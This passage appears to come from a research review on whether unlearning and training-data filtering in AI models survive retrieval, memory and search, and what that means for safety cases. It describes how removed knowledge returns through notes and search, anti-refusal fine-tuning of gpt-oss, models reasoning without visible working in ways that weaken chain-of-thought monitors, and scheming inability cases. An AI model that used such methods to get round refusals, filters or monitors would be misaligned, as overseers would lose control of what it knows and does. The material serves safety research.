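The paper's worked example doesn't settle whether the stored notes and pages covered the forgotten authors. It concerns Raven Marais, a forgotten author whose father was a lawyer and whose mother was a zoologist. When asked how Marais's early life shaped the author's style, Qwen after NPO didn't mention the parents' jobs. With memory, it mentioned the zoologist mother, which suggests that the stored notes included one about Marais. With search, it wrote about a different author, Simon Makoni, as one would expect if no page about Marais existed. Searching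 the notes and pages for the ten forgotten names would answer the question in a few minutes. Until somebody does this, AUBench is weak evidence on whether memory restores removed facts.

### Deleting a record from the store

A developer who controls an agent's memory can delete the records that contain a fact, but copies may survive elsewhere in the store. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agentic Unlearning* with an 8-billion-parameter medical model that keeps 2,000 notes and loads the five most relevant for each question. The memory system also writes summaries that combine several notes. On one set of medical exam questions, the agent correctly answered 88.3% of those it was meant to forget when only the targeted notes were deleted, and 72.0% when the whole memory was rebuilt from the retained notes.

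The 16-point difference comes from what simple deletion left behind. The remaining 72.0% is probably mostly the model's own knowledge, since the team did not change the weights in this comparison and the questions come from standard medical exams.

Wang and colleagues use "backflow" to mean the movement of information between a model's weights and its memory, in either direction. A note can bring back a fact that unlearning suppressed in the weights. The model can also recall a fact deleted from memory, mention it in conversation, and save it again as a new note. Their method therefore treats both the weights and the memory. It tracks which notes each summary came from, removes summaries that depend only on deleted notes, and marks summaries that draw on both deleted and remaining notes as outdated. It cleans the memory before unlearning the weights so that the model doesn't relearn the fact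 from an old note during training.

Limited-memory language models are meant to avoid this problem by learning in pretraining to look facts up in an outside database instead of memorizing them. Each record has three parts, for example "United States, capital, Washington, D.C.", and deleting the record should delete the fact. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested whether it does.

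The researchers ran each question three times. The first time, the database was complete. The second time, they deleted the record that held the answer, along with every version of it under another name, but left the lookup on. The third time, they also turned off the lookup, so a correct answer could come only from the model's weights. They did this for 12,228 combinations of fact, database and wording.

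With the lookup off, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time, or about 13 times. With the lookup on, it still gave the right answer in 0.7% of cases on the database its developers released, and in 3.7% to 13.6% of cases on small databases that Raeesi and Roed built.

The highest figure came from databases in which several other records pointed to the same answer. For instance, after the record for the capital of the United States was deleted, a record for the "seat of government" of the "Government of United States" remained. The search software returned that record and the model answered "Washington, D.C." With nothing deleted, the model answered only about a third of the questions on these databases correctly, so a residue of 13.6% means it still got the answer about two-fifths as often as before.

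Some of these surviving answers come from a software setting that returns the closest record even when none is similar enough to the query. Returning nothing in those cases would probably block some of the surviving answers, but it might also block correct answers about facts that nobody wanted to delete.

The 0.11% is very low, but it comes from a single model with only 382 million parameters. A model that has learned to look everything up may also do badly on any question when the lookup returns nothing, whether or not the fact is in its weights. Raeesi and Roed tested simple facts in English, and their result may not extend to knowledge that a model has to piece together from several records.

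With this design, it is easier to defend the claim that the weights lack a fact than it is with unlearning. But removing the fact from the whole system depends almost entirely on whoever runs the database, who has to find every record from which the answer could be worked out. Anyone who can add a record can also put the fact back.

### A filtered model with a browser

The agents in these experiments had either unlearned the facts or were designed to look them up. For a model with filtered training data, the most relevant evidence comes from gpt-oss, two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for hazardous material, especially in biosecurity, using filters it had developed for an earlier model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins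 and colleagues, 2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets to about half their size.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested how dangerous a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing could make the larger model. They trained it to stop refusing harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning to improve its web browsing and its performance on biology tasks. The resulting model did better on many biology tests, and the team attributes most of the improvement to the loss of refusals and to the browsing tool. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on three of the team's four internal biology tests, and one point above it on the fourth.

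The overall improvement does not show how much browsing contributed by itself. On one test the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, so simply being willing to answer would have raised the score. The improvement also does not show that browsing restored what filtering had removed, since a browser can help models that have lost nothing, as it did with Chen's untreated agents. Separating restored knowledge from this general benefit would require testing an unfiltered version of gpt-oss with and without the same browser.

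Wallace and colleagues did make a rougher comparison between gpt-oss and OpenAI's o4-mini, which has similar general ability but whose developers had not halved its biology data. After the same anti-refusal training, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. They conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

If so, browsing had little knowledge to restore, at least on these tests. But o4-mini is a separate model that may differ in many other ways, and the comparison mainly concerns the halving of ordinary biology data. It is much weaker evidence about the filter for hazardous documents, whose effect might not appear on tests that mostly use harmless questions as proxies.

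The browsing tests were also harder than Chen's, in which a local database often held the answer. On two of the biology tests, OpenAI blocked websites that might contain the answers, used a classifier to flag cheating, and had people review the flagged cases. The agent could still read background material, but it had to work out the answer from that. For another test, scientists wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used that were not available online, then added mistakes for the models to diagnose. Every model scored below 36.4%, the cutoff for the top fifth of the human experts. Search can't retrieve unpublished information, though a capable model may be able to infer some of it.

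SecureBio, an outside group, compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, and let both models browse. On average, gpt-oss scored three to five points higher. OpenAI cautions that the browsing software used for R1 made this comparison uncertain. As with AUBench, a poor search setup can make a model score lower than it would with a good one.

More recent work on filtered models, such as the study by Glarou and Jaggi, has focused on fine-tuning. A direct test of search could use the filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models. They can't reliably run a search tool, but ordinary software could search a library of papers and add the best matches to the prompt. The prompt might then contain five abstracts instead of only the right one, with some irrelevant and some contradicting each other. A filtered model might have more trouble than an unfiltered one telling which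 to use.

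## Whether the skill of using documents survives removal

A model can often copy an answer from a page that a search tool returns. Real projects usually require more, because the answer is spread across several documents written for readers who already know the subject. Integration skill is the ability to find, understand, combine and apply such documents. Removing knowledge might not affect this skill, since the skill doesn't depend on any single fact. Or it might weaken the skill by taking away the background needed to understand the documents.

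### From several manuals to one repair

Suppose the owner of an old industrial sewing machine asks a model to work out a repair from manuals. The machine skips stitches. Its needle carries thread down through the cloth, and a rotating hook underneath has to catch the loop of thread as the needle starts to rise. If the hook arrives early or late, the machine misses the stitch. A model that has never read about sewing machines has six things to do:

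1. Know what to search for. The owner complains of missed stitches, but the manuals cover the fault under "hook timing".
2. Judge the sources. The search finds the right manual, a manual for a later machine with a different hook, and some advice on a forum.
3. Understand the terms. The instructions mention "needle rise" and the "scarf", which is a notch in the back of the needle.
4. Combine passages. The machine's manual gives the needle height at which the hook should arrive, and a leaflet from the hook's maker gives the gap to leave between hook and needle.
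5. Fill in what the text leaves out. Neither document mentions fitting a new needle first, because any mechanic knows that a bent one would spoil the measurements.
6. Apply the result to a new case. This owner sews leather with a thicker needle than the manuals assume, so the gap has to change.

More documents can help with some of this. For example, a glossary would explain the scarf. The fifth step is harder to fix because writers leave out what they expect their readers to know.

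The experiments on filtered and unlearned models mostly test whether a model can find a stated answer. In the open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues, the prompt contained only the correct abstract, so the models didn't have to search for, judge or combine information. Peng and colleagues tested judgement a little by putting five false sentences beside the true one. Chen's agents wrote their own queries, but these were about celebrities and Harry Potter, whose names are easy to search for. OpenAI came closest to testing how well a model judges and combines information when it had gpt-oss look for mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, but it had no unfiltered version for comparison.

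### Medicine removed word by word

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They removed medicine from the training data as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and they tried to keep biology.

Document filtering drops a whole page when a classifier rates it as medical. Rathi and Radford also filtered individual tokens, because a page about farming may contain two sentences on vaccines. They did this either by loss masking, which keeps medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them, or by removal, which replaces each medical token with a placeholder.

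They measured the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. A 7,000-fold slowdown means that the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

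The slowdown does not measure how much training is needed to restore medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi trained their own token-filtered model with a billion parameters, and it needed only about 230,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford, however, found token removal harder to undo than unlearning. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model unlearned with RMU needed 13 times fewer tokens than a token-filtered model to catch up with an unfiltered one.

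The largest filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Their scores outside medicine hardly changed, apart from a slight drop in biology after token filtering.

In another test, the models wrote free-form answers to commonly searched health questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded them. Token filtering made the answers about four times less coherent and relevant and ten times less correct, according to the main text, though a figure caption gives the loss of correctness as up to twenty times. Document filtering did less damage. One filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" and then repeated "bacteria" over and over. Others wrote fluent answers that were false.

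### Could such a model read a medical paper?

Rathi and Radford ran no open-book test, so any conclusion about reading is an inference from these results. The bone cyst answer is still suggestive, because the model repeated the term from the question but put it in the wrong category. The researchers often observed that when a prompt contained medical words, the filtered models produced more of them but almost always used them incorrectly.

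A model like that could probably still copy a sentence from a paper, or match it to one of four answer options. It would have more trouble deciding whether a trial of an antibiotic was relevant to a patient with a bone cyst. But a paper gives much more context than a one-line question does, and the text around an unfamiliar word may make its meaning clear. These models are also small, and would read a difficult paper badly even if no medical knowledge had been removed.

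Rathi and Radford trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity, to distinguish medical tokens from others. The probes did only slightly worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But filtered models fell further behind when the probes had to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suspect that the first task only requires separating familiar text from unfamiliar text. If they are right, a filtered agent could recognize a paper as medical but still have trouble identifying whether it was about the right disease.

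The two versions of token filtering probably differ here too. A model trained with loss masking still processes medical words as context for the ordinary words that follow, whereas one trained with removal gets only placeholders. Rathi and Radford point out that the first model may have built up useful internal representations of the medical words. Neither model can write much about medicine, but the one trained with loss masking should be better at reading about it. Document filtering leaves stray medical sentences on other pages, which may also be enough to learn from. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

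### Narrow and broad removal

A narrow filter removes the hazardous papers but leaves general biology, so the model still learns what a protein or an infection is. *Deep Ignorance* aimed for something like this, and its filtered models could still use an abstract. A broad filter also removes neighbouring subjects, which should make the third and fifth steps harder because the model would lack the ordinary knowledge that a specialist paper assumes.

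A chess experiment provides some support for this. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld the training signal for one skill, getting the king out of check, and measured how much of it a model learned from the remaining data. When they also withheld training on related positions, in which a careless move would expose the king, the contribution from the remaining data fell by 63%. Withholding random groups of positions reduced it by 33% or 19%, close to the share of positions withheld. So a model can learn a good part of a removed skill from closely related training data.

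The neighbours are also what permitted users want. Glarou and Jaggi measured how far each kind of filtering raised a model's loss on the correct answers to exam questions. A larger rise means that the model finds the right answer less likely. These are the rises for their models with about a billion parameters, compared with no filtering:

| Filtering | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
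| Whole documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Single tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |

Token filtering did more than twice as much damage as document filtering to both medicine and biology. In both rows, the loss in biology is about a third of the loss in medicine, so token filtering was stronger on this test but no more selective. In Rathi and Radford's models with 521 million parameters, token filtering was more selective, doing less damage to biology than document filtering for the same damage to medicine. However, they measured prediction of research articles, while Glarou and Jaggi used exam questions.

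On either account, a developer who removes more medical knowledge must also lose more knowledge of biology. Rathi and Radford tried filters that removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and the more aggressive ones lowered performance in all areas. Larger models recovered some of this loss by learning more from the remaining text. A broadly filtered model would still give worse help to a veterinary student who uploads a paper on animal viruses, and to an attacker for the same reason.

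### Whether larger models need less background

Filtering had more effect as Rathi and Radford's models grew, but they worry that this trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a removed subject from a few examples that the filter missed, or from a few that a search tool put in its prompt. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

Marosi and Antal's work helps explain how both things could be true at once. They describe a model's skill at answering a check as a mixture:

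odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0)

Here f is the fraction of the skill's training examples that the developer keeps, and the odds are those of choosing a legal reply over one that leaves the king in check. Odds(1) comes from a model trained on all the examples, and odds(0) from a model that was trained on none of them but learned the rest of chess equally well. Odds(0) was about an eighth of odds(1) early in training and about a seventieth later, so the gap left by the filter widened as the models improved.

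The amount of data needed to close the gap fell over the same period. When Marosi and Antal put the missing examples back into training, their most advanced chess models learned the skill with less than 1% of the data a new model needed (or up to 7.5%, counting a short warm-up without those examples). They found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model after cutting documents about the programming language Rust to 3% of their usual share. At first, 18% of its attempts at short Rust programs compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After further training on unfiltered text, equal to 13% of its original training, the figures were 37% and 41%.

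Some of the chess models had trained only on games without checks. At the first check of a new game, they still ranked the human player's move first among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, almost as often as fully trained models did (68% to 71%). They could judge moves well but lacked a specific rule. If a filtered biology model is in a similar position, one paragraph stating the missing rule might be enough.

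Another of their experiments suggests otherwise. They trained a model on replies to knight checks, which can't be blocked. The model got much better at answering knight checks, but no better at positions where blocking was the only legal reply. A model given a document that works through one case may likewise fail to handle a different one. These results come from retraining, however, and learning from a prompt may work differently.

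Tests of learning from supplied documents have produced much lower scores than the 1,000 abstracts did. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten leading models 1,899 tasks based on material that was almost entirely missing from their training, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone system. The prompt contained all the new information each task required. The best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Without the documents, the solve rate was under 1%.

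None of these models had its training data filtered for the test. They lacked knowledge of much of the material because the experts had invented or altered it, but they kept their general background knowledge. They still failed most of the time. In more than half of its failures, GPT-5.1 ignored something in the documents, and in about three-fifths it misapplied something (many answers did both). When Gemini 3 Pro had to plan a drone delivery from the manual, it correctly refused to use a command that didn't exist but left out the required request for airspace. Every model scored lowest on the group of tasks that involved finding patterns in data or reasoning about a simulated environment. Within that group, the tasks with experimental data were easier, and GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of them.

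Tasks had 16.6 requirements on average, and a model failed a task if it missed any of them. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of such tasks. The scores also date from early 2026, and newer models may do much better. Even so, they show that a model can easily find a sentence in a manual and still be far from using the manual well.

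### Would the reasoning give it away?

Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain useful even if large models can learn a removed subject from search results. They argue that a model without the background would have to reason at length about the unfamiliar material in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A classifier that monitors this text would have much more information than it would from the user's question alone.

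Recent evidence weakens the reply. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested new models before their release and found that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives an example from mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

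A model has had a lot of practice at mathematics, though, and filtering would leave it with almost none in the removed subject. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) offers some reason to think that practice matters. The models it tested had memorized who a person's closest friend was and when that friend was born, but failed when asked in one step for the friend's date of birth. Training on combined questions fixed this only for people who had appeared in such combinations. By analogy, a filtered model might still need to write out its reasoning about virology long after it had stopped needing to in mathematics. The analogy is loose, because those facts were in the weights and a retrieved paper is in the prompt.

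A monitor can also read the retrieved papers, which may reveal the subject even if the model writes nothing down, but are less likely to reveal what the user means to do with them. Neither kind of monitoring covers a downloaded model that somebody runs privately.

### An experiment that would separate the steps

A useful experiment would give filtered, unlearned and untreated versions of one model the same tasks, and change only the documents in the prompt. Marosi and Antal's Rust models would be a cheap place to start, because a computer can check whether a program compiles and passes its tests. The prompts could go from easy to hard:

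| What the model gets | What a remaining gap would suggest |
|---|---|
| A page with the exact line of code it needs | It can't use even a stated answer |
| Several pages, each with part of the solution | It can't combine passages |
| The same pages and a beginner's guide to Rust | The guide doesn't replace the missing background |
| The same pages mixed with outdated ones | It can't judge sources |
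| A search tool and no pages | It doesn't know what to look for |

The pages should describe an invented Rust library. If the library were real, the untreated model could answer from memory, and its higher score would be weak evidence that it used the documents better. Both models would need the documents for an invented library, but only the untreated one would also have background knowledge of Rust. Repeating the tasks in a language that the treatment did not target would show whether the treatment had damaged the use of documents in general.

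The restored share at each level would then show where the damage is. If it were 0.95 with the exact line and 0.4 with several pages, filtering would be providing protection that a test with one abstract can't detect. If the beginner's guide then raised the 0.4 to 0.9, a user could remove most of that protection by adding a textbook to the prompt.

Marosi and Antal trained their models on stretches of 2,048 tokens, which leaves room for only a few short pages. A full version would need a larger model that can follow instructions and read long prompts. It should also cover a science, with both a narrow and a broad filter. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) has a suitable way to measure how much removal harms permitted users. After removing biology from a model's training, it tests medicine, chemistry and earth science separately from more distant subjects such as history. Running those tests with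 and without documents would show whether a broad filter hampers a chemistry student as much as it hampers an attacker.

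## What this means for safety claims based on missing knowledge

A developer who has removed hazardous biology knowledge from a model will usually want to tell regulators and customers that this makes the model safer. Tests of the model alone can't show that a service using it is safer if the service also reads uploads, searches the web and keeps notes.

### Safety cases and inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition in which the argument covers a system "for a given application in a given operating environment", so it has to describe the system's surroundings too.

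Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, applied the method to advanced AI. They illustrate the kinds of safety argument with a robber who won't steal a diamond. In an inability argument he is an infant, in a control argument he is in jail, and in a trustworthiness argument he could steal it but doesn't. A fourth kind relies on the word of a credible adviser. An inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, even if somebody publishes the weights and removes every restriction. The developer's testers work out how the system could cause a catastrophe, devise safe stand-in tasks, and show that the system still fails them after being fine-tuned on them. They also have to show that it will keep failing as it learns or as people modify it.

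Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, turned this into a template for safety cases about cyberattacks. One of its claims is that the system cannot raise a technical non-expert's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The evidence comes from security puzzles. In the most demanding tests, evaluators give the model tools such as a web browser, build agent software around it and fine-tune it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls the template a proof of concept and says a full safety case would also cover areas such as the developer's safety culture and staff training.

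Inability arguments get harder to make as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on them and that later ones mostly would not. This change has already begun in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Removing knowledge is attractive partly because it might let a developer keep making an inability argument about one dangerous subject while the model gets better at everything else.

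### Where the argument goes wrong

The tempting argument has three lines:

1. The model does no better than guessing on closed-book questions about hazardous biology.
2. So its weights lack the knowledge.
3. So the deployed system cannot help anyone with hazardous biology.

Line 2 doesn't strictly follow from line 1, because an unlearned model can hold residual knowledge that the questions don't bring out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states more generally that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability. But a developer can narrow this gap with more and better tests of the same model.

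More testing of that kind doesn't support the step from line 2 to line 3, which goes from a claim about the weights to a claim about the system. That step also requires that either nothing in the system can supply the missing knowledge, or the model can't use it when something does. For a filtered model with a search tool, the first condition is false unless somebody controls the search, and the open-book results are strong evidence against the second.

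The change of subject is easy to miss when a safety case doesn't say what system it covers. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's published inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). They write in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that they could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its tools, long-term memory and surrounding software. They recommend that developers give reviewers a description of the system. The omission matters more for a case based on removed knowledge, where it could decide whether the argument holds, because tools and memory can restore the knowledge.

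Clymer and colleagues described part of this problem in 2024. In their example, a system can't develop biological weapons at first, but then trains on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers steps it did not know before. They were considering changes to the weights, but an assistant that saves notes from those conversations could acquire some of the same knowledge with its weights unchanged.

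### Three claims and the evidence each needs

A developer can avoid the faulty step by saying which of three claims the evidence supports.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights lack the knowledge | Closed-book tests in several formats, with hints and after fine-tuning on harmless text, compared with a model that never saw the material | Removed facts come back although nobody supplied them |
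| The model cannot use the knowledge even with documents in its prompt | Open-book tests that range from one passage to many papers and a search tool, compared with an untreated model, and repeated after fine-tuning if outsiders can change the weights | The treated model's scores approach the untreated model's |
| The system gives no meaningful uplift | Trials that compare people who have the system with people who have only the same documents and a search engine | People with the system do substantially better |

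Each claim is more informative about practical risk than the one before it, but none implies another. A model unlearned with RMU may still hold the facts but be unable to read a paper about them, so the second claim can be true when the first is false. The third can be true when both others are false, if the documents are so clear that nobody needs help with them. It can also be false when both others are true, because a model that knows no virology could still help an attacker organize the work or repair ordinary laboratory equipment.

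Here is an example with invented numbers. A company filters virology out of a model's training data and sells access to the model as a laboratory assistant that reads uploaded papers. It also trains an unfiltered copy for comparison. Both models are tested on questions with four options, so guessing scores 25%.

| Test (invented scores) | Filtered model | Unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 26% | 70% |
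| Closed-book, after fine-tuning on harmless text | 27% | 70% |
| With a passage that states the answer | 85% | 91% |
| With six papers that each hold part of the answer | 48% | 74% |

The first two rows support the first claim. The third row refutes the second claim, with a restored share of (85 − 26) ÷ (91 − 26), or 0.91. If the filtered model also scores 26% without documents on the questions that need six papers, the restored share there is (48 − 26) ÷ (74 − 26), or 0.46. So filtering makes the model worse at combining papers, but the model is still far more useful with the papers than without them. A safety case that reported only the closed-book rows would look very strong because it would leave out these results.

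None of these scores settles the third claim, so the company runs a trial on a harmless planning task. It recruits 100 people without biology training and gives them all the same papers and a search engine. Half also get the assistant. Of the 50 people with the assistant, 16 succeed (32%), compared with 11 of the 50 without it (22%). The difference is 10 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +27. The company can't claim that it found uplift, let alone that it found none. To support a claim of no meaningful uplift, it would have to decide beforehand how large a gain matters, then run a trial big enough to exclude a gain of that size. Excluding a gain of 10 points would take roughly 150 people in each group, even if both groups did equally well.

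Goemans and colleagues add that volunteers in such trials lack the motives and practical constraints of real attackers. They think an inability case is less credible without reliable data on human uplift.

### Could the user just read the documents?

The best defence of knowledge removal against the open-book result is in a footnote in *Deep Ignorance*, which points out that if a search tool can find the hazardous material, a person can use the tool directly. The model then probably offers limited uplift, however well it scores with the document in its prompt.

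Their own test gives the defence some support, since they wanted questions that a non-expert with the abstract could answer easily.

This defence can also weaken the case for filtering, though. Many of the documents a filter removes are public papers and web pages. If reading them is about as useful as asking a model trained on them, the unfiltered model added little risk and the filter removed little. A developer who defends filtering this way therefore has to explain why knowledge in the weights helps an attacker more than the same knowledge in a prompt. One plausible explanation is that a model trained on thousands of papers can connect them and answer questions the user wouldn't have known how to search for, whereas a search returns a handful of pages. The defence then depends on integration skill, which researchers have yet to test directly in filtered models.

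The footnote's reasoning is weaker for some kinds of material, such as information scattered across many sources. A person can read any one of a hundred papers but may not have the months needed to read them all, while a model can read them in an afternoon. The agents that searched for facts about celebrities recovered about 80% of the gap, but the answer was often in one place in a local database. In early 2026, leading models usually failed at tasks that required applying a long unfamiliar document. A model could therefore help a lot with scattered information, but nobody has shown that a filtered model does.

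A person may also have the right paper and not understand it, especially if it is highly technical. The Singapore Consensus reports that leading models have surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. This is good evidence that models can provide uplift beyond what documents and a search engine give, but it doesn't show how much of that ability would survive filtering. If most of it comes from background knowledge of virology, filtering out that knowledge would remove much of the uplift even when the user supplies the paper. An experiment could test this by giving novices a difficult protocol and comparing how well they do with no model, a filtered model and an unfiltered one.

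Someone who works at a laboratory, or has stolen its files, already has its private documents, so the relevant measure is how much the model adds to them, not how it compares with a search engine. Goemans and colleagues raise a related concern that a state might fine-tune a model on a private database of software vulnerabilities that the evaluators have never seen, and get better results than they did. They suggest setting cautious limits on test scores to allow for this. The state could also connect the database to the model as a document store. OpenAI's test with unpublished laboratory procedures is the closest existing evidence on private material, but it doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

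Goemans and colleagues also want measures of uplift to include the number of attacks as well as their sophistication. Software can run many copies of a model at once, whereas a person can read only one document at a time. The footnote is also hard to apply to an agent that works without a person reading along, because there is no one who could make the model redundant by reading the documents themselves.

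### Who controls the documents

Everything a user sends to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can scan uploads, limit what the search tool returns, check answers before sending them, and close an account. If it also filters the training data, it can make a control argument that the model lacks the knowledge and the checks keep the knowledge from reaching it. Clymer and colleagues point out that any control argument requires the provider to keep the weights secure, because a thief could run the model without the checks.

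Filtering still adds protection because checks on what the model reads and writes sometimes fail. A check good enough to stop the model from using a hazardous paper should also stop it from repeating a hazardous fact it learned in training, but O'Brien and colleagues expect that classifiers on users' inputs will never stop every attack. Someone who gets past the checks on an unfiltered model can draw on everything it learned. With a filtered model, he also has to find the papers and get them past the checks, and each upload is another chance to catch him. This advantage shrinks if the provider's own search tool finds the papers for him.

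Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to any document store, no provider sees what goes in or comes out, and the developer can't withdraw the model. Goemans and colleagues conclude that a safety case for an open model needs more foresight, since it has to hold for whatever people build later. Clymer and colleagues note that advances in scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent, have substantially improved what existing models can do, and that a developer's testers are unlikely to find the best design first. They recommend a margin of safety, meaning evidence that the system fails even much easier versions of the dangerous task. A filtered model's closed-book score might stay low for years while better search software steadily improves what it can do with documents.

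The second claim is especially hard to support for an open model. No defence in *Deep Ignorance* withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages, and anyone who downloads a model can do both. The developer would mostly have to rely on the third claim and argue that the new model adds little to what people can already do with search engines and other open models. OpenAI made this kind of comparison between the fine-tuned gpt-oss and DeepSeek R1.

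Many companies are in between, because they build products on a model that somebody else hosts. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) consider a fictional robot maker that wants an AI coding agent to write its product software. They list the agent's tools, memory and accumulated context among the open challenges to an inability claim about the underlying model, and rate this challenge as high. They also note that AI developers don't currently give customers safety cases for models as components. A company that connects a filtered model to its own virology archive therefore has to test the combination itself, since the developer has never seen the archive.

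### Training a model not to look

Chen and colleagues' remedy for agents was to reward a model for not looking up or revealing the forgotten facts. This is a trustworthiness argument, because the agent could still look the facts up and the developer claims that it won't.

Clymer and colleagues give two reasons why good behaviour in tests may not last. The deployed system may face different conditions from the tests, and rare inputs that the tests missed may cause serious misbehaviour. The treated agent showed the first weakness when an added instruction to use a tool made it reveal more of the forgotten facts. A developer can report how often such an agent declines to search under a stated range of prompts, but can't use the result in an inability argument, because such an argument requires the model to fail even after somebody has trained it to succeed.

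Some guidance blurs this distinction. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives two examples of an argument that a system has limited capability. One is that the system can't cause serious harm however people modify or use it. The other is that safety training makes it refuse forbidden instructions in the scenarios tested. The second barely supports the first, because fine-tuning can remove refusals, as it did when OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss.

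Circuit breaking is harder to classify, because it looks like inability until somebody fine-tunes the model on ordinary text. It can form part of a control argument for a hosted model with secure weights, but it gives very little support to a safety claim about an open model.

Clymer and colleagues class knowledge erasure as a control argument, whether the developer filters the data or removes the facts afterwards by unlearning. They rate the argument as weak to moderate at best, because many ways of getting around controls, such as persuading an employee, don't depend on any particular fact. They conclude that a developer must combine it with other arguments. They also suggest checking regularly whether a system has relearned the facts and, if it has, resetting its memory or erasing the facts again. For an assistant that saves notes, that check would have to cover the notes as well as the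 weights.

### Giving the knowledge back on purpose

Retrieval can weaken a safety claim by restoring missing knowledge, but a provider can also use it to control who gets that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering a hosted model's training data and then giving only trusted users access to databases of dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both beneficial and harmful applications). A vaccine researcher vetted by the provider would get answers based on virology papers, while everyone else would use the same model without those papers. The provider could add a paper or remove a user's access without further training.

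They did not test this proposal, and it has two difficulties. First, the provider has to choose whom to trust. Anthropic lists exemptions for trusted users among the ways an attacker might get lasting help from a model in its document on ASL-3 safeguards (stricter protections for more dangerous models), though it considers this unlikely given its other measures. Second, the researcher may get a poor assistant, because a database supplies the papers but not necessarily the background that a model would have picked up by training on them.

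Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put the knowledge in removable parts of the network instead. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds small modules to each layer, one for each sensitive subject, beside a large core that is always active. The output of a layer is:

output = core(h) + m₁ · module₁(h) + m₂ · module₂(h) + …

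Here h is the layer's input, and each m is 1 if the provider switches that module on and 0 if not. During training, a batch of virology text always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Knowledge of virology therefore ends up mostly in its own module. With four modules, one training run yields 16 combinations of subjects, while filtering would need a separate model for each.

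The team first tested GRAM on children's stories, using a 26-million-parameter model. It then trained 800-million-parameter models on web text, code and scientific papers, treating virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as the sensitive subjects. A third set of experiments used models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Throughout, the team measured how well a model predicted text on a subject and converted the result into a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts the text about as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training.

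On the stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the subjects it was meant to keep, and separately filtered models scored 0.96. Its results were also close to filtering's on the scientific subjects, and removal became more effective as the models grew. GRAM had its clearest advantage when the team labelled only half the training data. Its ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, because the filter left unlabelled virology in the training data and the model learned from it. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialized in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

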